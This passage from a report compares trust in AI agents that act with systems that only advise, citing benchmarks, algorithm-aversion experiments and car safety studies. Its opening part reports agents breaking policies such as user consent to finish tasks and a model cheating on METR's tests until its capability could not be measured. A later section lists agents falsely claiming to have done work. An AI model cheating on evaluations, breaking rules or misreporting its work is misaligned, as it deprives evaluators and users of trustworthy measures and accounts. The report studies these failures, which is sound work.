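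*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) applies a similar rule to agents that use websites. It reports a completion rate and a "completion under policy" rate, which counts only tasks completed without violating any policies on matters such as user consent. According to the review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), leading agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% under policy, so about 38% of their successes involved a violation.

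Agents can also fail more often by leaving required work undone than by breaking rules. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes 165 tasks that prohibit certain actions or changes. Across 2,640 attempts, agents broke a prohibition in about 9%. In another 24%, they obeyed every prohibition but didn't do something the task required. The benchmark checks for specific prohibited actions and changes, while Cao and colleagues also count misleading statements, which may partly explain why their results differ. Scoring only procedure would be as misleading as scoring only results, since an agent can avoid every forbidden action by doing nothing.

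Forbidden routes also distort the tests that developers and users use to compare agents. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) placed either the correct answer or a matching wrong one in the information available to agents during a test. Scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the correct answer, so an agent could succeed by finding the answer instead of working it out.

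METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. The cheating made it hard to estimate the model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts runs that break the rules as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, R&D World reports. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measure of what the model could do.

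## Errors that take effect before anyone has judged them

Suppose the student's professor shares a surname with an administrator in the same department, and the assistant picks the administrator's address. If it only recommends the address, the student can notice the mistake, correct it, and lose a few seconds. The mistake will have changed nothing by the time she makes her next request.

If a student's AI assistant sends an email itself, and sends it to an administrator instead of her professor, the mistake affects its next steps. It may take the administrator's reply for the professor's answer and revise the project plan to match. Each later step can be sensible given what the assistant believes. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* that an agent's mistake can become an action before anyone notices. By the time the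 student notices, she has to correct the plan as well as explain the email.

Acting can also expose an error that advice would leave hidden. An email to an address that doesn't exist usually bounces, and the agent can try again, whereas a wrong address in a recommendation goes unnoticed until somebody checks it. The administrator's address is more dangerous than a non-existent one because the email arrives and nothing seems wrong.

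### How small error rates add up

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 98% per step, it would complete a thirty-step task without a mistake about 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). To do so 95% of the time, it would need to be right on about 99.8% of steps.

Independence means that a mistake on one step makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, 98% accuracy on each of the thirty steps could leave anywhere from 40% to 98% of tasks free of mistakes. The figure is 40% if no task contains more than one mistake, because each step then fails on a different 2% of tasks. It is 98% if all the mistakes fall in the same 2% of tasks.

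Real mistakes probably cluster somewhat, because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 96% of steps right on the other half, its average is still 98%, but about 65% of its tasks are free of mistakes. Mistakes also cluster when one leads to another, as with the administrator's reply. For a given average accuracy, clustering leaves more tasks free of mistakes but puts more mistakes in each task that fails.

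The 55% figure also assumes that nobody repairs anything. If the agent or the user catches some mistakes before they do harm, the success rate rises quickly:

| Share of mistakes repaired in time | Chance that a thirty-step task succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Half | 74% |
| 90% | 94% |

Mistakes on some steps cannot be repaired. Dizon and colleagues contrast reading data, which has few consequences and is reversible, with deleting it, which is hard to undo. Suppose 90% of mistakes are repairable on 29 of 30 steps, but the last step is sending an email that nobody can recall. The success rate falls only from 94% to about 92%, but that one step now accounts for roughly a quarter of the failures. A checkpoint before the email would therefore help much more than one before a typical step.

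Tests of whole errands show that agents often fail, but not that compounding errors are the reason. Olieslagers and colleagues used simulated users to test Fo, an assistant made by the company they work for. Fo completed 71% of the errands, while general-purpose models in a basic set-up completed 50–64%. In 94% of runs with a deliberate trap, Fo did only what the user had agreed to, compared with 59–75% for the basic set-ups. The company calls this figure "trust", but it measures the assistant's conduct, not people's willingness to depend on it.

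### Trust in an adviser after an error

The best-known experiments on how errors affect trust in algorithms are in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In five studies with over 2,300 participants, people and a statistical model both forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by departing air passengers. Participants chose whose forecasts would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some saw the model's results, some saw their own (or, in one study, another person's), some saw both and some saw neither.

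The model was better in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's on the business-student task and nearly twice as large on the passenger task. But participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Among those who saw both sets of results, 83% saw the model do better, but this group was among the least likely to choose it.

Confidence ratings suggest a reason. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people with no experience of it and 2.49 among those who had seen only its forecasts. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts barely changed after they saw their own mistakes. Even after seeing the model err, participants were no more confident in themselves than in it, but when they were equally confident in both, most chose the human forecasts.

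This fits with the finding by Logg and colleagues that two-thirds of people chose an algorithm over themselves, since those people had not yet seen the algorithm's results. It is also harder to defend as sensible learning than a student's loss of trust after one bad booking. The student may not know whether she would have done better, whereas many of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants could compare the model's results with their own. But little money was at stake. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10, and the participants' own forecasts $1.38. Both usually missed the narrow target that earned a bonus, so some participants may have thought the difference mattered little.

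The choice in these experiments resembles delegation, although they are often cited as evidence about advice. In the first study, participants committed to using either the model or their own judgement for ten forecasts before seeing any of them, so they could not accept the model's good forecasts and reject its bad ones. The result may therefore carry over to agents better than most findings about advice do. However, the errors were less like an agent's because they occurred in unpaid practice rounds and had no consequences.

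In a later experiment, following bad advice did cost money. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people act as managers of a flood-protection organisation. In each of ten rounds of a judge-advisor task, participants forecast a river's water level with advice from either an "algorithm" or an "expert". They then learned the actual level and paid for every centimetre of error. Both advisers gave identical numbers. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their initial tokens, but the other nine were good.

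After the bad forecast, the weight people gave to advice did not fall more for the algorithm than for the expert. Between the second and tenth rounds, it rose by about 0.28 more for the algorithm. The sample was small, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level only after adjusting for participants' initial expectations. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that reliance on algorithms recovers faster than reliance on people, but it shows that one costly error need not lead to lasting aversion.

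Recovery may depend on still seeing the advice. A participant who ignored the algorithm entirely in round two still saw its forecast and then how accurate it was, but a student who stops delegating after a bad booking no longer sees what the agent would have done. The careful and careless agents from the earlier example succeed in 90% and 70% of runs. If she starts out thinking she is equally likely to have either one, a single failure lowers her confidence that she has the careful agent from 50% to 25%. Nine successes in a row would then raise it to 76%, but if she never uses the agent again, it stays at 25%.

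She could still get that evidence if the agent kept proposing bookings without making them. Her first impression may also matter a good deal, since earlier research cited by Pochampally and colleagues suggests that early interactions with a multi-purpose AI strongly influence later decisions to delegate.

### Trust after the damage is done

No experiment seems to have shown people the same AI mistake as a proposal in one condition and as a completed action in another, then compared the loss of trust. One reason to expect a bigger loss after the action is outcome bias, which would make people judge the agent more harshly if its mistake did harm, whoever they blame for that harm. Part of the extra loss could also be reasonable. A wrong address in a draft shows that the assistant confuses names, and sending the email shows that it also doesn't check before it acts.

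A mistake can lower trust only if somebody notices it. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues sorted agent failures described on Reddit into 23 categories, such as falsely claiming to have done something or using up time and money without making progress. They asked 73 experienced agent users about each category. The failures that participants rated as most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. If these ratings are accurate, the worst mistakes are the least likely to correct a user's excessive trust. But the ratings don't show how often people miss such failures in practice, and participants may have rated some failures as severe because they are hard to notice.

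When a mistake comes to light, the system can respond to it. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines *trust repair* as something an autonomous system does, such as apologising, in response to a violation that has lowered trust. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, tested two explanations in a simulated military mission. Each of 44 students followed a guide, either a robot or a human soldier, that could detect explosives. After a good start, the guide led the student towards an explosive that went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but causing no harm.

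In one mission, the guide then explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the guide on a five-point scale before the explosion, after it, and after the explanation:

| Explanation | Belief about the guide | Before | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
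| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Admitting an error restored almost all of the students' belief in the guide's good intentions and honesty, and some of their belief in its ability. Explaining the explosion as a choice also restored some belief in its ability, but made the students think the guide cared less about them. The pattern was similar for the robot and the human.

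This experiment is closer to delegation than most experiments on advice, because the students had to stay near the guide and could not detect explosives themselves. But every guide gave an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come with time rather than from the explanation. The guide and the explosion were also virtual, and the students' willingness to take the guide on another mission did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

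The distinction between error and choice matters for agents because they make many choices that users never see. If an assistant tells a student that it mixed up two people with the same surname, she may think it less able but still on her side. If it says that it noticed both names and guessed because asking would have taken too long, she learns that it values speed over her reputation. The second explanation may lower her trust more, but it better helps her decide when to let the assistant act.

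Explanations may also lose their effect after repeated mistakes. The University of Michigan reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. This may be appropriate, because a robot that keeps making mistakes deserves less trust, and an apology that restored trust without making the robot more reliable would encourage overreliance. An apology also does not undo the damage, since the administrator still has the email.

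### When more automation costs more

Human-factors researchers have studied what happens when a system does more of the work and then fails. In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it covered later stages of the work or did more within a stage. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation and −1 if it always falls.

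| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in routine operation | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed and people had to take over. The results were less consistent for workload and for situation awareness, which is how well people understood what was happening and what would happen next. With more automation, workload fell in six experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Situation awareness fell in five, rose in two and did not change in four.

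In their meta-analysis, Onnasch and colleagues chiefly claim that the drawbacks of automation increase sharply when it moves from analysing information to selecting actions. In medicine, this is the step from diagnosing a patient to recommending a treatment. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that people who choose the actions themselves stay aware of the situation and are better prepared to take over.

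The claim does not show that acting agents are riskier than advisory systems, because the meta-analysis compares two kinds of advice. A system that recommends one of three internships has already selected an action, but the student still has to carry it out. The comparison therefore does not isolate what changes when a system takes an action instead of recommending it. If the claim is right, some of the drawbacks that people associate with agents already arise when a system recommends an action.

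The evidence for a sharp rise is also thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and both were by the same three researchers, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Because few of the original studies reported effect sizes, the meta-analysis ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effects than of their size.

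Jamieson and Skraaning object more fundamentally. They argued in 2019 that these trade-offs are absent in complex work settings, and in a later exchange with the researcher David Kaber they questioned whether experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that their behaviour arises from interactions between the parts and is hard to predict by studying the parts separately. They prefer to build principles from observations of complex work.

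Their objection is a good reason not to apply the correlations directly to a power station or a hospital. But if results from simple tasks don't predict complex ones, the absence of a trade-off in a complex workplace may be weak evidence about a student and her email. Her task looks more like the simple experiments, except that "failure" in the meta-analysis meant that the automation stopped and the person took over. An agent that writes to the wrong professor hasn't stopped, and the student gets no signal to take over.

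### Trust, attention and skill

The meta-analysis does not include trust among its outcomes. Performance after a failure depends mainly on skill and awareness of the situation, and a person can lose both while still judging the system's reliability accurately. If a programmer lets an agent write all her code because it is right 99% of the time, her trust may be well calibrated, but she could still struggle to fix the remaining 1%. More accurate reliability figures would not help her fix those errors, but writing some of the code herself might.

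*Complacency* has more to do with attention. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey use the term for when people monitor an automated system too little and detect its failures less well than they would if they did the task by hand. The crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who did not notice that their ship was off course until it ran aground, may be an example. Excessive trust can lead to complacency, but Parasuraman and Manzey find that complacency occurs mainly when other tasks compete for attention. They find it in both experts and novices, and simple practice does not remove it. A student who doubts her assistant may therefore still miss the wrong address if she is revising for an exam while it works.

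*Automation surprise* happens when a system does something its operators didn't expect, or fails to do something they expected. Sarter and Woods studied it among pilots and traced many surprises to mode confusion, in which the crew misunderstand what the automation is currently set to do. In the Nagoya crash described above, an extreme case, the pilot was trying to land while the autopilot was following a command to abort the landing. A car that brakes for a nonexistent obstacle can surprise even a driver who knows exactly which systems are on.

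Software agents can cause mode confusion too. Suppose the student lets her assistant send routine messages without asking, forgets the setting, and a week later asks it to "write to the professor". She expects a draft, but the assistant sends the email. She may trust its writing exactly as much as she should and be paying full attention, but she is wrong about what it has permission to do. A clear display of the current setting would help her more than a record of how accurate its emails have been.

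## Drivers' trust in systems that warn and systems that brake or steer

Car safety systems can respond to the same hazard with either advice or action. If the car ahead stops suddenly, one system sounds an alarm and leaves the braking to the driver, while another brakes by itself. Carmakers have sold many of both kinds, so researchers can compare how ordinary drivers use them on real roads.

### Three pairs of systems

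| Hazard | System that warns | System that acts |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the car ahead | Forward collision warning alerts the driver, who has to brake | Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a crash is imminent |
| Drifting out of the lane | Lane departure warning beeps or vibrates if the car leaves its lane without a turn signal | Lane departure prevention steers slightly, or brakes lightly on one side, to bring the car back |
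| Speeding | A speed warning lights up or sounds when the car exceeds the limit | A speed limiter holds the car to the limit |

Systems that act differ in how much control they take from the driver. A speed limiter may let the driver override it by pressing the accelerator harder, or it may hold the car to the limit whatever she does. Lane departure prevention intervenes only when the car is near the edge of the lane, whereas lane centring steers continuously.

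Warning and braking systems also differ in who chooses the action. In the four-stage model, a collision warning acquires and analyses information, and the driver then selects an action and carries it out. Automatic braking covers all four stages. If cars that brake automatically have fewer crashes than cars that only warn, it could be because the car chose the right action or because it carried the action out. Testing a spoken instruction to brake would help to separate these explanations, though in most rear-end emergencies the right action is fairly obvious.

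Cars that brake automatically usually also warn the driver. PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), studied 98 million American vehicles in *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025). Every car in the study with automatic braking also had collision warning. In such a car, the system advises while the driver still has time to react, and acts after that. Studies therefore compare warnings alone with warnings backed by automatic braking.

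### Compliance and reliance on silence

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* means responding when the system signals a hazard, and *reliance* means relaxing when it does not. Since "reliance" has a broader meaning in this report, Meyer's narrower kind is called *reliance on silence* here. Meyer's example is a cockpit light that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can make the engine fail. A pilot who acts when the light comes on is complying, and one who stops checking for ice because the light is off is relying on silence.

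False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less on silence. Designers can often reduce one only by accepting more of the other. Suppose a collision warning has to judge 100,000 situations, and 100 of them would end in a crash unless somebody acted. With invented but plausible error rates, two settings of the same system might perform like this:

| Setting | Real threats detected | Real threats missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are real |
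|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 95 | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| Strict | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |

A driver with the sensitive setting has good reason to doubt any particular warning, but can be fairly confident that there is no threat when the system is silent. A driver with the strict setting should take warnings more seriously. She should also trust silence less, because her system misses four times as many threats. If a researcher asked both drivers how much they trusted their systems, they might give the same answer, the first because she trusts the silence and the second because she trusts the warnings.

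How a driver should respond to a warning also depends on the downsides of the response. Looking up at the road has almost none, so it makes sense even if only 9% of warnings are real, but braking hard at every warning would not make sense at that rate.

People don't perfectly match their compliance to a warning's validity. In an experiment from *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students tried to detect a visual signal with the help of an indicator that was either on or off. They partly adapted to the indicator's validity but kept responding to warnings that were not valid, which were especially hard to ignore when the indicator was integrated with the information they were judging. Compliance can therefore overstate how much people trust a system.

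Drivers' responses to warnings can also understate their trust in the system, because a warning can be correct but unnecessary. *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, points out that many people neglect to signal when they change lanes, which sets off the lane departure warning. The system is right that the car is leaving its lane, but the driver is doing so on purpose. She may ignore the beep and still trust the system to warn her correctly if she falls asleep.

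Researchers cannot measure whether drivers comply with automatic braking, because the car does not wait for the driver to respond. If the car warns first, researchers can observe compliance only when the driver has time to brake before the system does. Otherwise, they cannot tell whether the driver was about to react or had decided to ignore the warning.

Drivers still treat a system's silence as a sign of safety when the system brakes rather than warns. They may even rely on it more, since a driver who expects the car to stop itself has less reason to watch the road. The clearest evidence comes from systems that act continuously. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) cite recordings of everyday driving with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead. With both systems on, drivers looked away from the road more and were five times as likely to browse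 on their phones. Some of this difference may arise because people switch the systems on when the road is quiet or when they want to use the phone. The recordings are also weak evidence about emergency braking, which does none of the routine driving.

With systems that act, researchers can also observe whether drivers override an intervention, for instance by steering against it, or switch the system off. Overrides are hard to interpret as a sign of distrust because, as described earlier for agents, their number also depends on how often the system is wrong. Switching off is easier to interpret, although drivers may do it for reasons other than distrust.

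### Needless beeps and needless braking

A driver who hears a needless beep can see that the road is empty and carry on, but needless braking slows the car before she can judge whether it was needed. It also affects the driver behind her.

This difference should change how sensitive designers make the system. Suppose a needless stop does a tenth as much harm as the average crash that the system prevents. With the sensitive setting above, automatic braking would prevent 95 crashes, but its 999 needless stops would do as much harm as about 100 crashes, so drivers would be slightly better off without it. With the strict setting, it would prevent 80 crashes and its needless stops would do as much harm as 10, so the net benefit would equal preventing 70 crashes.

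For warnings, the ranking reverses and the sensitive setting does better. If a needless beep does a thousandth as much harm as a crash and the driver always responds in time, the sensitive setting has a net gain of about 94 and the strict one about 80. But if the false alarms make her ignore a fifth of the real warnings, the sensitive setting's gain falls to 75. One solution is to warn early, while a crash is still in doubt, and brake only later, when it is nearly certain.

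Automatic braking systems sometimes brake needlessly. NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints that they had braked with no obstacle in the road, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. Truckers have also reported that overpass shadows and guardrails on curves set off the brakes. In Land Line's opinion piece *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*, a driver describes how a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway made her truck jackknife and nearly crash into the median.

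These reports show that false interventions can be dangerous, but not how common they are. The complaints don't include a count of the trucks that never braked needlessly, and truckers who oppose a braking mandate have a reason to publicise the worst cases. Sudden braking is also much more dangerous for a heavy truck on snow than for a car on a dry road.

### What drivers leave switched on

IIHS has sent observers to dealerships at least three times to check which systems were on when owners brought their cars in for service. The first study covered only Hondas. Two later ones covered several makes, but only cars that keep the driver's last setting when the engine restarts. In the earlier of these, *Crash avoidance and driver assistance technologies* (2018), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues examined 983 cars from nine manufacturers in 2016. In the later one, Cox and colleagues examined 2,384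 cars from six manufacturers in 2023.

| System | Year | Share switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Any lane departure system | 2016 | 51% |
| Any lane departure system | 2023 | 87% |
| Lane departure warning, in cars without steering intervention | 2023 | 59% |
| Automatic emergency braking, where drivers can switch it off | 2023 | 93% |
| Visual speed warning | 2023 | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 2023 | 14% |

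In both studies, drivers kept lane systems that steer switched on more often than systems that only warn, the opposite of what we would expect if people generally disliked having a machine act for them. In 2016, cars that could steer themselves back into the lane were 35% more likely to have their lane system on. In 2023, the difference was 54% after adjusting for manufacturer, vehicle age and other factors. But the 2023 figure depends on only 22 cars that had just a warning, of which 13 had it on. With so few cars, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 39% to 77%.

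In a larger sample of 2,362 cars whose lane departure prevention let drivers choose between warning and steering, 76% had steering on, 11% had only the warning on, and 13% had neither. Drivers may not have chosen these settings, since Reagan and colleagues found that most optional settings were still at the factory default. Settings also varied by manufacturer, with steering on in 97% of Mazdas but only 35% of Fords, where the warning alone was more common (42%).

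Design details seem to matter about as much as whether the car acts. In the 2016 study, 54% of warning systems that vibrated were turned on, compared with 46% of those that beeped, according to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017). In 2023, lane systems that drivers had to switch off through a menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button. Some cars also let drivers use the steering without the warning, and drivers who choose this may simply prefer the steering because it is quieter.

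A driver may trust a system and still switch it off because its warnings come too often. In Reagan and colleagues' study, owners who had switched off their lane system were more likely than others to find its warnings distracting and unnecessary.

Speed warnings are the clearest case of drivers rejecting the more effective form of warning. Cox and colleagues cite evidence that audible alerts reduce speeding, whereas drivers can easily miss a purely visual one. In an earlier survey, over 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible alert on, but only 14% of cars with one had it on. Cox and colleagues also cite an estimate that widespread use of audible alerts would cut fatal crashes by about 5%. At 14% use, the reduction would be about 0.7% if the users were typical drivers, and probably less in practice, since people who like to speed have the most reason to switch the alert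 off. Factory settings may partly explain the low use, since at least one Mazda model came with the warning off, according to its manual.

None of these speed systems could hold a car to the speed limit, so the figures do not show whether drivers would prefer a limiter to a warning beep. Drivers' high acceptance of automatic braking is a poor guide to whether they would accept a limiter that nobody can override. Such a limiter would stop drivers from speeding, which many do every day, while automatic braking only stops them from crashing.

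### Trust after real use

Steering systems fare worse in questionnaires than in the dealership data. In 2016, 54 IIHS employees borrowed cars for anything from a single trip to several weeks and drove a total of over 33,000 miles. They rated their trust in each system on a scale from −2 to 2. Average trust was 0.71 for forward collision warning, 0.67 for adaptive cruise control, 0.53 for lane departure warning and 0.20 for active lane keeping, which applies force to the steering wheel to help keep the car in its lane. The difference between the two lane systems was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Drivers complained that active lane keeping detected lane markings inconsistently and that its steering was sometimes inappropriate or uncomfortable.

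Drivers may thus trust a system that steers less than one that warns, yet leave it on more often. Both results can hold, partly because they concern different systems. Active lane keeping works for much of a journey, so the driver feels its clumsy corrections. Lane departure prevention, which most cars in the 2023 study had, acts only when the car nears the edge of its lane, so leaving it on bothers a careful driver very little. The employees had also agreed to keep the systems on and use them as often as possible, so their ratings measure how much they trusted the systems, not whether they would have chosen to rely on them.

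Frequent warnings did surprisingly little damage to trust. Drivers of the Honda reported at least one collision warning on 70% of days, compared with 10–18% for the other three cars, and many said its warnings came too early or were unnecessary. Trust in the Honda's collision warning was the lowest of the four, but not significantly so. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference, and the participants, who worked at a road-safety institute, may be more patient with warnings than other drivers.

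Adaptive cruise control scored 0.30 in the Honda and 0.93 in the Infiniti, a larger gap than the one between lane departure warning and active lane keeping. Many drivers said that the Honda changed speed late and harshly. How well a car acts therefore seems to matter to drivers at least as much as whether it acts or only warns.

### Effects on crashes

The best evidence that acting can be safer than warning comes from rear-end crashes. Automotive Fleet's *Automatic Braking Cutting Rear-End Crashes* (2016) reports an early IIHS comparison, and Autoblog's *Automatic emergency braking prevents rear-end crashes* (2022) reports a larger one by PARTS, based on 12 million crashes in 13 states. The table shows how much lower the crash rate was than in cars with neither system:

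| Crashes | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end, IIHS 2016 | 23% | 39% |
| Rear-end, PARTS 2022 | 16% | 49% |
| Rear-end with injuries, PARTS 2022 | 19% | 53% |

The 2022 figures imply that for every 100 rear-end crashes in cars with neither system, there would be 84 if the cars had a warning and 51 if they also had automatic braking. Adding automatic braking therefore prevents about 39% of the crashes that remain with a warning alone. Drivers turning the systems off cannot explain much of this difference, because over 90% of the cars that IIHS observed in 2016 had front crash prevention on.

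The gap does not measure distrust either, because a driver who believes a warning and complies with it fully might still brake half a second too late or too gently to avoid a crash.

The figure for warnings alone is also becoming dated. PARTS did not estimate it again in its 2025 study because too few newer models have a warning without braking. That study found that cars with both warning and automatic braking had 49.1% fewer rear-end crashes and 55.3% fewer with moderate or worse injuries. The reduction in all rear-end crashes rose from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology. CollisionWeek's *GM, UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports a similar result for General Motors cars, in which automatic braking reduced injury crashes by 57% and lane keep assist reduced them by 14%.

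Cars with and without a system may also differ in who drives them and how far, so PARTS uses crashes that the system could not have prevented to estimate how much each group of cars was on the road. If cars without automatic braking have 100 rear-end crashes for every 100 of these control crashes, and cars with it have 51, the estimated reduction is 49%. The estimate would still be too high if buyers of automatic braking were particularly careful to keep their distance from the car ahead.

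Differences between cars or their drivers can inflate estimates of how much a system reduces crashes. IIHS reports that, in one study, Nissan Rogues with the partial automation system ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. But the apparent benefit was no larger on high-speed roads, where drivers are most likely to use the system, so something else about the cars or their drivers probably explains part of it.

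The evidence for lane systems is weaker and less consistent. PARTS found that a warning alone did not significantly reduce single-vehicle road departures, but that they fell by 5.3% when the car could also steer. An earlier IIHS study found that the warning cut relevant crashes by 11% and injury crashes by 21%. In the study of Rogues, lane departure prevention had no significant effect on lane departure crashes.

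Whether drivers switch a system off matters much more here. PARTS knows which systems a car left the factory with, but not which ones were on when it crashed. If half of drivers switch off a lane warning, an 11% reduction in crashes across all cars that have one would mean a reduction of about 22% in the cars where it is on. A steering system could therefore look better than a warning just because more drivers leave it on.

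Many drivers in lane-drift crashes also could not have responded to a warning, even one that was accurate and fully trusted. IIHS researchers examined 631 of these crashes and found that the driver was physically incapacitated in 34% of them. A system that steers can at least bring the car back into its lane, though IIHS questions whether such a driver could then retake control.

Trust also fails to match effectiveness because drivers rarely see automatic braking at work. A driver may hear lane warnings every day and form her own opinion of them, but years can pass before the car needs to brake for her. She cannot learn from her own driving that automatic braking roughly halves rear-end crashes. In Lee and See's terms, she has little evidence of its performance, so her trust must rest mostly on what she knows of its purpose and on what others tell her.

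Published averages for automatic braking don't show a driver when to trust it less. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with automatic braking were overrepresented in rear-end crashes with older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. The study did not measure effectiveness directly, but its results suggest that automatic braking may help less in these conditions. A driver who expects the same protection on ice as on a dry road would trust the system about the right amount on average, but too much when roads are icy.

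### American and European rules

Regulators have begun to require systems that act. A 2024 US standard requires new cars and light trucks to have collision warning and automatic braking, including for pedestrians. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) and detect pedestrians in the dark. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour for vehicles and 45 for pedestrians. NHTSA expected the standard to save at least 360 lives a year.

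Major manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking standard. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had not consistently avoided contact at high speed and in low light. Safety advocates call the delay unnecessary. The carmakers' trade association has asked a court to review the standard, which it predicts will "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers".

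Ninety-three percent of drivers leave automatic braking on, which counts against this prediction but doesn't disprove it. A system that brakes at higher speeds has to decide whether to brake while the obstacle is further away, which could mean more false alarms. However, the standard includes tests to limit false activations (Jacob, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Delaying Mandatory Automatic Emergency Braking Requirements Until 2031*).

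The European Union's General Safety Regulation also requires automatic braking and lane keeping in new cars, but for speeding it accepts a warning. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) explains that new vehicles there must at least show a visual alert and follow it with a sound or vibration. Cox and colleagues add that a driver can switch the system off, but it comes back on the next time she starts the car. A car with the alert on may therefore show only that the driver did not bother to switch it off.

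### From the road to the computer

Driving gives little reason to think that people resist machines simply because they act. Drivers seem to object more to noise, clumsy steering and warnings they don't need. But automatic braking requires much less trust than an agent that writes emails or books flights, because it is a backup. The driver still does all the ordinary driving, and the car brakes only if she has failed to. An email agent with the same role would let the student write her own messages and step in only to stop one from going to the wrong address. Most people would probably leave such an agent on too, but that would be little evidence of whether they would let it write to their professor.

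Adaptive cruise control with lane centring is closer to delegation, since the car takes over routine work for long stretches, but the driver can still see the road. If the car brakes for a shadow, she knows at once that it has made a mistake, and she can usually correct its steering by hand. The student cannot see the files her assistant has read or the messages it has considered sending, and she may learn of a mistake only from an annoyed reply.

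An emergency intervention also lasts a few seconds and has one purpose, which the driver nearly always shares. But an AI agent may work for hours on a task its user described in two sentences. Even if it makes no technical errors, it can do something the user did not want, such as booking the cheapest flight when she would have paid €20 more to leave after breakfast.

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance may be more useful for agents than any of the figures about cars. When an agent is unsure and asks for help, its user can comply with the request. The rest of the time, she has to decide how far to rely on its silence. A driver can check a system's silence against the road ahead, but when an agent has worked unseen for an hour, its silence may mean either that everything is going well or that it has not detected its own mistake.

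## Watching and correcting computer-use and web agents

Computer-use agents work on the same screens as people. They look at a web page or desktop, decide what to do next, and click, scroll or type. This makes their work easier to follow than that of an agent that only exchanges data with other programs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how people check one such agent, Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser. In one task, the agent works out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The user sees the live browser on one side of the window and the agent's plan, a description of each action, and a summary of each group of actions on the other. After the agent reports its answer, the user can still review the text and screenshots.

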